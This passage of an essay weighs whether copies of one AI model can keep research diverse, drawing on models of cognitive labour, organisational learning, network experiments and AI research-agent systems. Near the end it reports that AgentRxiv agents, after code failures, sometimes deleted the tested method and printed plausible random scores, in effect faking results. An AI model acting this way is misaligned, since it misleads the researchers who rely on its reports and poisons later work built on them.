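The losses in these examples are small. Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example with a loss of about 4%. In an example with three firms, each firm's average falls from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes, for a related hiring market, that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. If the shared algorithm is much more accurate than the alternatives, everyone is better off using it.

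Part of the argument carries over to research. Kleinberg and Raghavan imagine a committee that has filled one post and can either hire the next person on its list or meet again to make a new list. It should meet again if the first condition holds. A laboratory choosing several projects from a set of proposals faces a similar choice, and it might identify a good idea that the first ranking missed if it ranked the proposals again before each selection. But copies of the same model would repeat their shared errors in every ranking, so the laboratory would gain less than the committee.

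The paradox depends on competition. Each firm adopts the algorithm because it ignores the other's loss, whereas a company that runs all the copies bears every loss itself and can use different methods for different choices. The paradox could return if rival companies all ranked research ideas with the same model. Research also differs from hiring because a laboratory can return to a rejected idea once new results make it look better, and because the values of projects do not add up, since one breakthrough may make a dozen other projects unnecessary.

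### Many viewpoints in one model

One reply to these arguments is that a language model, unlike a single researcher, has learned many ways of thinking, because it is trained on far more writing than one person could read, by millions of people who often disagreed. It may be able to approach a problem as a physicist, a statistician or a critic of its usual method would, and a thousand copies could try many of these approaches at once.

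Copies benefit only if the model can still use those viewpoints after its later training, which may have made some of them very rare. The viewpoints must also lead to different errors, not just different wording. Suppose a company divides a very large number of copies equally among 20 viewpoints, and the errors of copies with the same viewpoint have a correlation of 0.5. If errors are unrelated across viewpoints, the average correlation is 0.025 and the copies are worth up to 40 independent opinions. But if a few habits shared by every viewpoint produce a correlation of 0.1 across viewpoints, the average rises to 0.12 and the copies are worth at most about 8 independent opinions, so most of the benefit is lost.

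Raising the sampling temperature is not enough to produce different viewpoints. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised it on Fermi problems, the spread of a model's estimates grew by 30 to 70%, but the estimates still centered on the same wrong answers, and the correlation between copies' errors stayed between 0.83 and 0.98.

The group must also recognise a good idea when only a few copies have it. On the Fermi problems, at least one of 30 copies came within a factor of ten of the reference answer 57% of the time, but their average did so only 33% of the time. Some of the close estimates were probably lucky, and nothing in the group's answers distinguished them from the rest. In research, an experiment can sometimes identify the good idea. But if copies of the same model decide which proposals to test, they may reject an unusual one for the same reason that they rarely propose it.

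## The case that diversity can be arranged among identical researchers

Researchers can agree about which approach is best and still divide their effort among several. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argued that scientific communities often need to do this. In the 1920s and 1930s, most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift because geophysicists had apparently shown that the forces needed to move continents were impossibly large. A few geologists, such as Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory, which turned out to be right. Kitcher thinks geology benefited from their persistence, even if it was unreasonable given the evidence at the time.

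On this view, a group needs varied effort, and members who think differently are only one way to get it. Rules, incentives or orders might produce the same variety among copies of one model.

### Ten workers and two methods

Kitcher imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models. They all agree that crystallography is more promising, so they all choose it. They never find the structure, because only guesswork would have worked.

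A numerical example shows how much a group can lose this way. Suppose that exactly one of two methods is right, A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and that n workers using the right method find the answer with probability 1 − 0.5^n. If ten workers all use A, their chance of success is

0.6 × (1 − 0.5^10) ≈ 0.60

If five use each method, it is

0.6 × (1 − 0.5^5) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.5^5) ≈ 0.97

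Five workers are already very likely to find the answer if A is right, so the other five are far more useful working on B. But a worker asked which method is more likely to be right would pick A, even if she knew that the other nine had chosen it. Ten copies would probably all pick A too, and a group of copies is less likely to include a member who stubbornly prefers B.

For returns of this kind, Kitcher derives the best number of workers to put on A:

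N/2 + ln(p_A/p_B) / 2k

N is the total number of workers, p_A and p_B are the chances that each method is right, and k measures how quickly extra workers exhaust a method's potential. In the example, k is ln 2, or about 0.69, and the formula gives 5.3. A large group can benefit from variety by moving very few workers. If 1,000 copies are all using A, moving ten of them to B raises the chance of success from 60% to over 99.9%.

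Some methods produce little until many people work on them, so dividing a group among such methods may leave them all short of workers. Kitcher shows that if the better method needs the whole workforce to reach its full potential, everyone should use it.

### Credit and assignment

Kitcher suggests that self-interest can lead researchers to divide the work when pure devotion to the truth does not. Suppose whoever finds the answer wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it.

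| Workers on A and B | Group's chance of success | Prize chance for each worker on A | Prize chance for each worker on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 59.9% | 6.0% | – |
| 9 and 1 | 79.9% | 6.7% | 20.0% |
| 6 and 4 | 96.6% | 9.8% | 9.4% |
| 5 and 5 | 96.9% | 11.6% | 7.8% |

When all ten workers use A, one who switches to B raises her chance of the prize from 6% to 20%. Others follow until six use A and four use B, and then nobody gains by switching. The group is then almost as likely to succeed as with the best possible split.

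Science's priority rule creates a similar incentive by giving the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first and little or nothing to rivals who were close behind. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) explains the rule as a way of allocating effort among research programmes for society's benefit. A researcher who joins a crowded programme will probably get no credit, so she has a reason to work on something else.

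A company could offer copies credit too, such as computing time, but this works only if they judge the odds reasonably well, and copies are likely to misjudge them in the same way. Suppose ten copies all believe that A has a 95% chance of being right, when its real chance is 60%. If they all use A, each expects a 9.5% chance of the prize, while a copy that switched to B would expect only 2.5%. None switches, so the group succeeds 60% of the time. A manager with the same mistaken belief who applied Kitcher's formula would still put three copies on B, and the group would succeed about 95% of the time.

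Credit can also fail when a method needs many workers. Kitcher represents this case by supposing that a method's chance of success with n workers is

p(3x² − 2x³), where x = n/m

Here p is the chance that the method is right, and m is the number of workers beyond which adding more makes no difference. Suppose that m is 300 for both methods, that A and B are right with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 as before, and that 1,000 workers are all using A. Each has a 0.06% chance of the prize, but one who moved to B alone would have only about a 0.001% chance. So nobody moves, although 700 workers on A and 300 on B would be certain to find the answer. Kitcher's remedy is laboratories whose directors can move all their staff at once. In this example, a laboratory of 51 people would gain by switching together.

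An AI company can assign 300 copies to method B without waiting for a laboratory director to see an advantage in moving. Kitcher imagined a "philosopher-monarch" with complete control of the scientific workforce, and a company that runs all its own researchers has nearly that power. However, it can only assign copies to methods that someone has thought of. If the manager is another copy of the same model, method B may never occur to any of them.

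### Mavericks and followers

Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulated scientists exploring a research topic without knowing which approaches were good. They represented the topic as a grid of 101 by 101 squares. Each square is an approach, similar approaches are close together, and the height of a square is the importance of what a scientist would learn from that approach. Most of the grid is flat, but it has two hills.

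The simulated scientists followed one of three rules. "Controls" ignored everyone else and tried to climb. "Followers" moved towards the best nearby approach that someone had already tried. "Mavericks" preferred nearby approaches that nobody had tried. Ten mavericks took an average of 80 rounds to find both peaks, while ten controls took 6,075 in the runs where they succeeded. Ten followers never found both. A group of 400 followers explored 17% of the squares on the hills, but adding ten mavericks raised this to 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks helped followers get unstuck, and that a mixture of the two was ideal in many fields.

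They point out in a footnote that a mixed group is equivalent to a group of identical scientists who each choose a strategy at random. A company could therefore give every copy the same instructions and use random numbers to choose which copies act as mavericks.

However, *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) identified mistakes in the code of the simulation that had supported mixing. On flat ground, the controls stood still 98% of the time, and isolated followers moved back and forth between the same two squares. In corrected simulations, groups of 100 always found both peaks, whichever rule they followed. Controls were fastest, averaging 42 rounds, compared with 52 for followers and 54 for mavericks. Mavericks also no longer helped followers. A group of 100 followers explored 23% of the hills alone and 21%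 when 50 mavericks joined them, so the mixed group's entire gain came from the mavericks' own discoveries.

Alexander and colleagues distinguish between scientists working on different projects and scientists having different ways of choosing projects. Kitcher's argument supports only the need for different projects, which identical scientists can achieve. To illustrate this, they gave every scientist the same rule, to steer away from any other scientist who came too close, and the scientists spread out. Groups of 100 took a median of 37 rounds to find both peaks, compared with 54 for mavericks. The comparison slightly favors the new rule, because it also gave scientists on a hill a small chance in each round of guessing the direction of the peak.

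Thoma (2014), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, rebuilt the model and found that mixing strategies can help after all. Thoma thought it unrealistic that followers repeated finished work and that scientists knew only about approaches right next to their own. In the new model, "explorers" look for untried approaches far from other people's work, and "extractors" look for untried ones close to the best existing work. When scientists could see and move only one square, all-explorer groups made the fastest early progress. When they could see and move at least three squares, mixed groups did best. Mixing also made results more predictable. At a range of ten squares, the standard deviation of the share of the topic's value found after 150 rounds was 12.5 percentage points for all-extractor groups and 3.1 for groups with 40% explorers.

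Copies of a model that has read a whole field's literature probably resemble scientists with a long range. Thoma found that when scientists could move anywhere on the grid, mixing explorers and extractors still helped, but progress slowed because extractors neglected the lower hill once someone had found the higher one. Explorers were also much less productive than extractors, who each found more than four times as much value at a range of ten. Thoma suggests that human explorers need extra rewards, such as fame or grants for novel work. A company could just tell some copies to explore and judge the group by its total output.

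Not everyone concludes that identical researchers are enough. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor* (Muldoon, 2013), a review of these models, argues that many of the benefits of dividing research come from differences among the researchers. The models also make it easy to do something different, because a simulated scientist can always step onto an untried square if one is nearby. A language model told to avoid the usual method may produce only a slight variation on it, or every copy may produce the same alternative. Researchers have tested this by seeding copies, which means giving each one a different starting direction.

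### A society of ten thousand agents

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Research City, which Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) describe in *A Society of Researchers*. They organised some ten thousand AI research agents under rules modelled on human science. They work at Transformer Lab, a Canadian company that the news outlet The Logic described as a four-person startup. The agents run on the company's research tool, Primus. BetaKit's *Transformer Lab wants to automate research with new AI tool Primus* reports that the company has opened the tool to customers, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

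Asaria and colleagues base the design on six principles:

- Agents should have a purpose, such as advancing their field, and not a fixed goal. They can then report a failure or abandon a project without having failed at their job.
- Institutions should shape what agents do, because instructions alone are unreliable. In one simulated market, enforced rules cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while a written instruction not to collude made no reliable difference.
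- Nobody, human or AI, should tell the agents who lead projects what to work on. They should propose their own work, and institutions such as independent review should decide which proposals get resources.
- The designer should build in diversity and maintain it.
- Checking results should be an established part of the system.
- Agents should keep lasting identities and records of their work, so that others can consult and cite it.

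A few hundred of the agents are principal investigators, who decide what research to propose. Each belongs to a lab and has a risk tolerance, which determines how far it will stray from the lab's area. They also have different roles. Mavericks propose risky work, followers extend promising results, and skeptics try to replicate or refute what others have found. The designer can change the proportions of these types, which would be very hard to do in human science.

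A human "mayor" issues a call for proposals with a budget and a deadline and chooses which labs receive it. Each investigator then writes a proposal or explains in writing why the work is not worth doing. Three AI judges score every proposal separately, one on whether the method supports the claim, one on whether the work is worth its cost, and one on whether it is worth the risk. The best proposals get computing time, and each successful investigator directs about a hundred agents that carry out the project. Investigators present their results at occasional conferences, which gives different approaches time to develop before everyone sees which is ahead. Instant sharing might make the whole group settle on one approach too early, as can happen in James March's model of learning in organisations.

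Asaria and colleagues object to having a planner assign the work, because knowledge about which questions are promising is scattered among researchers. The objection is weaker when the researchers are copies, since they start with the same knowledge, but it becomes stronger as each copy builds up its own record of experiments.

In its first calls, the system produced about 150 proposals and funded a few dozen. The judge that rated boldness gave scores about 12 points lower, out of 100, than the other two judges. Asaria and colleagues acknowledge that this judge may be too harsh or that bold proposals may be scarce. If they are scarce, calling some agents mavericks has not been enough to make their ideas bold.

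The mayor first asked the labs to improve the pretraining of language models, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text, but did not suggest a technique. After reading the literature, the labs proposed to study growth, which means building a large model from a smaller trained one instead of training it from scratch. One lab found a small benefit but could not say whether the training of the small model should count against it. Another found that the answer to a similar question depended on how it did the accounting.

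A third lab then rebuilt the whole training process and counted the compute used to train the small model as part of the large model's total. The grown model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 17% lower than that of the same model trained from scratch. The lab estimated that growth reached that quality with about 30% less compute. It ran each version three times, and the gap was nearly a hundred times larger than the variation between runs from scratch. However, other labs tested whether growth is still better when the small model's training is counted, and they did not all agree. The mayor has issued another call to settle the question.

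This disagreement is encouraging in one respect, because the labs had exchanged no messages and did not simply repeat each other's conclusions. But they were not fully independent, since in one project an agent found another lab's experiment on the shared computing system, mistook it for its own earlier work and cited its results.

The labs' choice of topic was less varied. Mavericks, followers and skeptics were all free to propose any way of improving pretraining, but their work converged on growth. The labs may have shared a habit of thought, or growth may have been the best idea available. The mayor added to the convergence by basing later calls on the labs' papers, which made the calls narrower. When the mayor issued a call with no set direction, some labs proposed work unrelated to growth. Asaria and colleagues plan to measure how diverse the funded projects are, which would help show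 whether the roles have much effect.

They have not yet compared the system with a single planner or a crowd of unorganised agents given equal computing power. They cite an earlier experiment in which 16 agents with investigators, review panels and reputations produced better and more novel findings than independent agents on the same budget. They hypothesise that a planner would have had to know in advance that accounting was the problem, whereas their system could fund the lab that proposed to investigate it. But the first lab's paper had already raised the accounting question, so a planner who read it could have ordered the same experiment.

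## Does fast sharing make a group settle too early?

Research City uses occasional conferences so that its labs do not settle on one approach too soon. If instant sharing does make groups settle too early, one of the main advantages of copies is also a danger. This worry goes back to a simulation by James March, an organisation theorist at Stanford University.

### March's model

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, simulated an organisation of 50 people trying to learn the answers to 30 yes-or-no questions. Each right answer is either 1 or −1, chosen at random. A person's belief on each question is 1, −1 or 0, where 0 means no view. These beliefs also start out random, so the average person begins right about ten questions, wrong about ten and undecided about ten.

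The organisation has a "code", which stands for the procedures, norms and rules in which it stores what it officially believes. The code starts with no view on anything. Two kinds of learning then take place in every period:

- People learn from the code. Where the code has a view and a person disagrees with it, she adopts the code's view with probability p₁.
- The code learns from the people who are right about more questions than it is. Where most of them disagree with it, it adopts their view with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)^k. Here k is the number of these people who disagree with the code minus the number who agree with it.

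Nobody in the model learns directly from another person or from the world. March assumes that the organisation can tell whose beliefs are more accurate than the code's. Mistakes pass between people and the code along with true beliefs, until everyone's beliefs match the code and learning stops.

March found that organisations ended up knowing more when people learned slowly from the code, the organisation's shared set of beliefs, and did best when the code also learned quickly from people. The code can learn only from people who disagree with it, and fast learners stop disagreeing too soon.

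A simple case shows how much this can matter. Suppose that everyone agrees with the code except one person, who disagrees about a single question and is right. In each period the code adopts her view with probability p₂, and she gives it up with probability p₁. The chance that the code learns from her in time is

p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)

If p₂ is 0.5, this chance is 91% when she learns slowly (p₁ = 0.1) but only 53% when she learns fast (p₁ = 0.9). An organisation of fast learners would lose almost half of such discoveries.

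March also mixed fast learners (p₁ = 0.9) with slow learners (p₁ = 0.1). For any average speed of learning, the mixed organisation ended up with more knowledge than one in which everyone learned at that speed. Slow learners contributed most of the new knowledge, while fast learners gained most from it. A person therefore has no reason to learn slowly when her colleagues learn fast, and an organisation that leaves the choice to its members may have too few slow learners. An AI company would not have this problem, because it could decide how often each copy reads the shared findings.

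Replacing people can also help. In March's model, some people left in each period and newcomers with random beliefs took their places. The newcomers knew less on average than those they replaced, but some of them were right where the code was wrong. A moderate amount of turnover made the code more accurate after 20 periods when people learned quickly from it, but turnover made it less accurate when they learned slowly, because many left before they had learned much.

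Turnover mattered most when the right answers changed over time. In one set of simulations, each right answer had a 2% chance of reversing in every period. An organisation with fixed membership learned for a while, but once its members agreed they could no longer adapt, and their beliefs eventually became no better than guesses. When each member had a 10% chance of leaving in every period, the organisation kept a moderate level of knowledge throughout.

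### Starting with identical beliefs

Suppose the 50 members are copies of one model, which answers 24 of the 30 questions correctly and six incorrectly. The code starts with no beliefs, so every member is more accurate than the code, and the members all agree. On every question k is 50, so if p₂ is 0.5 the code is almost certain to adopt all 30 of their beliefs in the first period. After that, no member is more accurate than the code or disagrees with it, so the organisation stays permanently at 24 right answers and six wrong ones.

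Slow learning does not help these copies, because it can only preserve differences that already exist. Turnover does not help either if the company replaces each copy with another copy of the same model. March noted that turnover is a much less efficient source of exploration when recruits' beliefs are close to the code, and identical recruits are the extreme case. The human organisation starts with far less knowledge, since its average member is right about only ten of the 30 questions, but it can finish with most of them right because different people know different things.

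Unlike the people in March's model, real copies can run experiments. A copy that tests one of the six wrong beliefs may find the mistake and then know more than the code. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which added experimentation to March's model, found that it greatly helped an organisation to learn, although too much of it did harm. So identical copies can learn, but a mistaken belief will survive if none of them thinks it worth testing. And if a copy does discover something, its discovery will be lost, like that of March's lone dissenter, if it defers to the shared view before the group has learned from it.

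### Rugged landscapes

March's questions are independent, so an organisation can correct one answer without affecting the rest. In research problems, however, whether one choice is good often depends on others. Researchers usually model this with an NK landscape, which biologists first used to study evolution. A solution consists of N yes-or-no choices. Each choice contributes a value that depends on that choice and on K of the others, and the value of the solution is the average of these contributions.

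Suppose a team designing a training method has two choices to make, so N is 2. It can use an old or a new optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights) and a low or a high learning rate, which sets how large the adjustments are. Each choice affects how well the other works, so K is 1.

| Optimiser | Learning rate | Optimiser's contribution | Learning rate's contribution | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
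| Old | Low | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Old | High | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| New | Low | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| New | High | 9 | 8 | 8.5 |

Ann uses the old optimiser and the low rate. She is on a local peak, where changing either one alone makes her results worse, so she stays at 6 even though changing both would give her 8.5.

Beth uses the old optimiser and the high rate, which is worth only 3.5. If she works alone and changes one thing at random, she has an even chance of reaching 8.5 or 6. But if she can see Ann's result, she will copy it, and both will be stuck at 6. If they wait one round before comparing results, half the time Beth will have found the best solution and Ann can copy her.

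When K is 0, the best setting for each choice doesn't depend on the others, so there is only one peak and anyone can reach it by changing one choice at a time. When K is N − 1, its maximum, similar solutions have unrelated values, so each solution has a 1/(N + 1) chance of being better than all N of its neighbours. With 20 choices, there would be about 50,000 peaks among roughly a million solutions.

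Lazer and Friedman (2007) simulated groups searching landscapes of this kind. Each agent copied its contacts' best solution if that was better than its own, and otherwise tried changing one choice. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, repeated the comparison with 100 agents and 15 choices. On landscapes with many peaks, agents who copied the best solution they saw did better in the long run when each had only a few contacts than when everyone was in contact with everyone. When there was only one peak, they all found it eventually, and copying the best solution was the quickest way to find it.

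How well a group does depends on how often its agents copy each other as well as whom they can see. Lazer and Friedman found that groups whose members copied each other more often did better at first and worse later.

Too little contact is also harmful. Fang, Lee and Schilling (2010) simulated organisations divided into partly isolated subgroups, and found that a small number of links between subgroups gave the best long-run results. Many links let a moderately good solution spread everywhere before the subgroups had explored much, while almost no links meant that a subgroup could not pass on a good solution it had found. *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* modelled how cultures accumulate inventions, and similarly found that the group's average payoff was highest at an intermediate number of contacts per person, even though the number of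 different inventions fell steadily as contacts increased.

### Noisy results

The agents on an NK landscape know exactly how good each solution is, but researchers often don't, because a good method can do badly in a few trials. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this problem in two papers (2007 and 2010) with simulated scientists who choose between an old method, whose success rate they know, and a new one. Each scientist uses whichever method she thinks is better, shares the results with her contacts and revises her beliefs. If the new method is better but everyone comes to believe it is worse, nobody uses it, so nobody finds out that they were wrong. Zollman found that in some conditions, groups whose members saw fewer of each other's results were more likely to settle on the better method, but took longer.

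A simplified version shows why. Suppose the old method works half the time and the new one is slightly better. Ten researchers each try the new method a fixed number of times and abandon it if it works in fewer than half of the trials. They can pool their results and decide together, or decide separately.

| True success rate of new method | Trials per researcher | Chance that the pooled group gives up | Average number who give up separately | Chance that all ten give up separately |
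|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 1.7% | 1.7 | Almost 0 |
| 51% | 10 | 38% | 3.5 | 0.003% |
| 51% | 1,000 | 2.2% | 2.5 | 0.0001% |

When the researchers work separately, some wrongly give up on the new method, but others almost always continue and can later show that it is better. The pooled group sees all the evidence at once and makes one decision. It runs a serious risk of giving up only when the difference between the methods is small and there are few trials.

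Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?*, found that Zollman's result does not hold across different settings of his model. They argued that only results that hold across settings should guide real institutions, and called reducing contact "a robustly poor recommendation". According to a summary quoted in *What is the Zollman effect?* (2020), they concluded that the effect occurs only when it is hard to tell which method is better. Larger groups are also safer, because one scientist's misleading results count for less among many accurate ones. A company with thousands of copies that can each run many cheap experiments should therefore worry less about settling too early than a small group that can afford only a few expensive training runs.

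Even on hard problems, a company can keep its copies from settling too early without restricting communication. Zollman found that strong initial beliefs can also protect a group, because stubborn scientists keep testing a method after disappointing results. A company could get the same effect by assigning a few copies to keep testing the new method, as a manager could divide the workers in Kitcher's example.

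### Experiments with people

Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, ran 256 web-based experiments in which groups of 16 people searched for the best solution to a complex problem. They compared eight communication networks, using a problem that should have favoured the slower ones. Instead, groups did better in networks that spread information quickly. People in those networks also explored more, the opposite of what Lazer and Friedman's simulation would suggest.

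Barkoczi and Galesic think the difference comes from how people chose what to copy. Mason and Watts's participants were much more likely to adopt a solution if two or three of their contacts were already using it. When Barkoczi and Galesic gave simulated agents a similar rule, copying the most common solution among three contacts if it was better than their own, well-connected networks did better than less connected ones. In every network, groups also found better solutions with this rule than by copying the best of three contacts. A new solution has to reach several people before others copy it, so the group keeps exploring longer.

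AI agents working on a measurable problem are more likely to see a list of the best scores. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) tested such conditions in competitions among 180 data scientists, who had to choose which variables to include in a statistical model. One competition had 14 possible variables, and so 16,384 possible models. In each of 15 rounds, a participant could add or remove a variable, or copy a better model from a leaderboard. If a change made the model worse, the software restored the earlier version.

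Brackbill and Centola ran eight trials, each with two groups working on the same problem from the same starting points. In the well-connected group, the leaderboard showed the top four models in the whole group. In the sparsely connected group, each person saw only the models of four fixed neighbours. After the first round, the average model was 69% better in the well-connected groups than in the sparsely connected ones. By the end, the sparsely connected groups had done better in all eight trials, and their best models were on average 20% better. The sparsely connected groups found the best possible model in four trials, while the well-connected groups never found it. Both kinds of group explored in the same share of their decisions, but people in the well-connected groups explored variations of the same few models.

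Of the human experiments, this one is closest to the work of AI research agents, although its rules deliberately resemble Lazer and Friedman's model. People could copy only better models and could never keep a worse one while they worked on it. The results show what happens when people follow these rules, but not how often researchers choose to follow them. Agents told to beat the current best score may be under similar constraints, and may converge on an early leading solution.

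Partial contact can also help a group combine ideas. *Collective minds* describes an experiment by Derex and Boyd (2016), in which groups of six people tried to discover three levels of virtual chemical compounds. Groups that worked as three pairs and exchanged members twice reached higher levels than groups that worked together throughout. According to *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, partly separate groups find different solutions, which people can then combine into something that a fully connected group would not have reached. AI copies could easily use the same arrangement, since a copy can join another team with its whole record of work while a duplicate stays with the original team.

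### Taking breaks from each other

*How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018) describes an experiment that varied how often people could see each other's work. Groups of three tried to find the shortest route that visited 25 cities on a map and returned to the start. Each person made 17 attempts at each map, of up to 50 seconds each. Some people saw the other two members' latest routes on every attempt after the first, others on every third attempt, and others never.

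In a second set of trials, people could also save their own best route and reload it with one click.

| Contact | Groups that found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group | Groups that found it when people could save routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 33.3% | 21.4 | 39.1% |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 | 39.3% |
| None | 44.1% | 30.5 | 38.1% |

Groups with occasional contact found the shortest route more often than groups with constant contact, and their average routes were equally good. Groups with no contact found it about as often as those with occasional contact, but their average routes were worse. Compared with no contact, constant contact therefore improved the average route but made groups less likely to find the shortest one.

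Even the person who was ahead improved most after a period apart. The others' routes were worse than hers overall, but they contained correct sections that hers lacked. When people were in constant contact, their routes were more alike, so the leader had less to learn from the others.

Saving routes removed the advantage of taking breaks. People with a saved route tried 20 to 29% fewer different routes because they kept returning to the one they had. AI agents also often work from a saved copy of the best program so far, so two teams that never communicate may still explore very little if each starts every attempt from its own best version.

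### Copying answers and sharing facts

Most of these models treat communication as copying somebody's solution, but researchers also tell each other facts, suggest ideas and point out mistakes. *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) tested networks of 16 people on a task that required them to gather information and propose theories that explained it. People in tightly connected clusters found more varied information but came up with less varied theories. A research group might therefore want to share raw results widely while letting members interpret them separately.

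*Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) compares copying with collaborating in a simulation of 16 agents. Each agent and each possible solution has one of 100 skills. An agent can see the solutions right next to its own, and those a little further away that match its skill. When it copies, it moves to the best solution any of its contacts has, if that is better than anything it can see. When it collaborates, it keeps its current solution and asks its contacts what they would try next, which lets it also see nearby solutions that match their skills.

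On landscapes with many peaks, the best solution found by agents that only copied was worse than the best found by agents that worked alone. Agents that collaborated did better than either. Sparse networks were best for agents that mostly copied, and fully connected networks were best for agents that mostly collaborated. When groups collaborated for at least the first of ten rounds and copied for the rest, both the best member and the average member did better in a fully connected network than in a sparse one.

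In this model, collaborating is better than working alone only if the agents have different skills. If all 16 agents have the same skill, asking a colleague reveals no solution that the agent could not already see. Copying is then the only useful form of communication, and it works best in sparse networks. Copies of one AI model would be in this position unless their contexts gave them something like different skills.

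### Scientists who consult the same AI

*Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2025) adapts Lazer and Friedman's model to human scientists who use an AI system. In the simulation, 100 scientists search a landscape with 20 choices, each of which depends on five others. They can copy a better solution from a contact, change one choice at random or ask the AI about the last four choices in their solution.

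In one version, the AI gave everyone advice based on the most successful scientists' solutions. In a personalised version, it tested all 16 combinations of those four choices within each scientist's own solution and recommended the best. O'Brien and colleagues also simulated scientists without AI, and a mixed community in which half had the personalised system. They ran each simulation 1,000 times.

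When scientists consulted the AI instead of copying a contact, the shared advice helped at first, but the whole community soon settled on a mediocre solution. Their solutions also became alike faster than without AI. Personalised advice gave the best results when scientists asked for it a quarter of the time. When they asked three-quarters of the time, the community with personalised advice also settled too early, and the mixed community did best.

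O'Brien and colleagues then had scientists consult the AI instead of exploring. Shared advice gave the worst results at every setting they tried. Part of a successful scientist's solution often failed when combined with another scientist's choices, so in later rounds scientists mostly rejected the advice, but asking for it still used up a turn. The community therefore stagnated even though its members kept some of their differences. Personalised advice had a similar problem when scientists asked for it too often, because the AI eventually ran out of improvements to suggest.

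The mixed community did well because scientists with AI found large improvements early, and those without it kept exploring after the advice had stopped helping. This resembles March's mixture of fast and slow learners. But the AI in this model has no ideas or biases of its own. The shared version only passes on pieces of other scientists' work, and the personalised version searches a small part of the problem without error. The model therefore shows what can go wrong when everyone gets the same advice or relies on it too much, but it doesn't cover advisers with mistaken beliefs or communities made up entirely of AI researchers.

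### Which problems make instant sharing costly

Instant sharing does little harm when there is one good solution and each step towards it is an improvement. If a thousand copies are looking for the cause of a software fault, the first to find it should tell the others at once. Bernstein and colleagues did not expect breaks in sharing to help with such problems, or with extremely rugged ones, where even very similar solutions differ in quality and part of someone else's solution is of no use. Instant sharing does the most harm between these extremes, when there are several good approaches that researchers can improve step by step, and moving from one to a better one means accepting worse results for a while. Choosing a new way to train a model is often like this, because an established method has had years of small improvements and a better one may perform worse until it has been improved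 too.

Fast sharing makes a group settle too early only if early results are also a poor guide to later ones, as they are when experiments are noisy and the group can run only a few. If a few experiments can reliably identify the best approach, the group loses nothing by adopting it together.

The harm from settling early also depends on whether a company needs a good average or one outstanding result. A company that uses copies for routine programming mostly cares about the average, which sharing improves. March argued that in a competition to be the best, only average performance matters against a single rival, but variability matters more as the number of rivals grows. Several independent projects may therefore have a better chance of coming first than one coordinated project, even if their average result is worse.

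A short deadline favours sharing, because groups with less contact start more slowly, but they may not stay behind for long. In one of Brackbill and Centola's trials, by the fifth of 15 rounds most people in the sparsely connected group had better models than anyone in the other group. Copies could finish five rounds of many kinds of work in an afternoon.

A company can slow convergence without cutting off all communication between copies. It could let them report faults and raw data immediately but hide their scores for a while, or remove a shared forum during the early part of a project. But separation only gives differences time to develop. Ten isolated teams of copies that begin with the same method and the same first experiment will probably develop the same approach, so the company would gain little by keeping them apart unless it also gave them different methods or first experiments.

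## Can copies combine what each has learned?

If a company gives isolated teams different methods and first experiments, the teams should learn different things, which the company then has to pool. Copies can share what they have learned through text, through activations (the internal numbers a model computes as it works) or through their weights, while people can use only text. The claims by Patel and Hinton that copies could share knowledge almost instantly depend on activations and weights.

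### Text

Agents can share notes, code and files much as people do. In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) gave agents a shared archive of research papers. Each "laboratory", a group of agents, tried to find better ways of prompting a small model, GPT-4o mini, to solve the 500 mathematics problems in a standard test. For each project, the agents read five papers by human researchers and five from the archive, then ran experiments and wrote a paper.

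GPT-4o mini solved 70.2% of the problems with a plain prompt. One laboratory raised this to 78.2% over the course of 40 papers, and three further runs averaged 77.4%. When Schmidgall and Moor removed the archive of earlier reports, accuracy almost stopped improving after about ten papers, at less than 74%. Later projects therefore benefited from the written reports of earlier ones.

In another experiment, three laboratories could read each other's papers as soon as they appeared. They reached 76.2% after seven papers, while the single laboratory had needed 23, and their best method reached 79.8%. But they wrote 120 papers for $280, compared with the single laboratory's 40 for $92. Their best method solved only eight more problems than the single laboratory's, and with three times as many attempts at the same 500 problems, some of that gain could be luck. Two laboratories also sometimes ran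 similar experiments before either had published.

Some of the papers contained invented results. When an experiment's code failed, the agents sometimes deleted the method they were testing and made the program print plausible random scores. Schmidgall and Moor checked the code and outputs by hand before counting any result. Without such checks, other laboratories could have built on the invented results.

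Reading also limits how much copies can share. If 1,000 copies each write a 1,000-word report every day, each copy has to read a million words a day to keep up, and the group has to read a billion. A million words may be more than a copy's context can hold.

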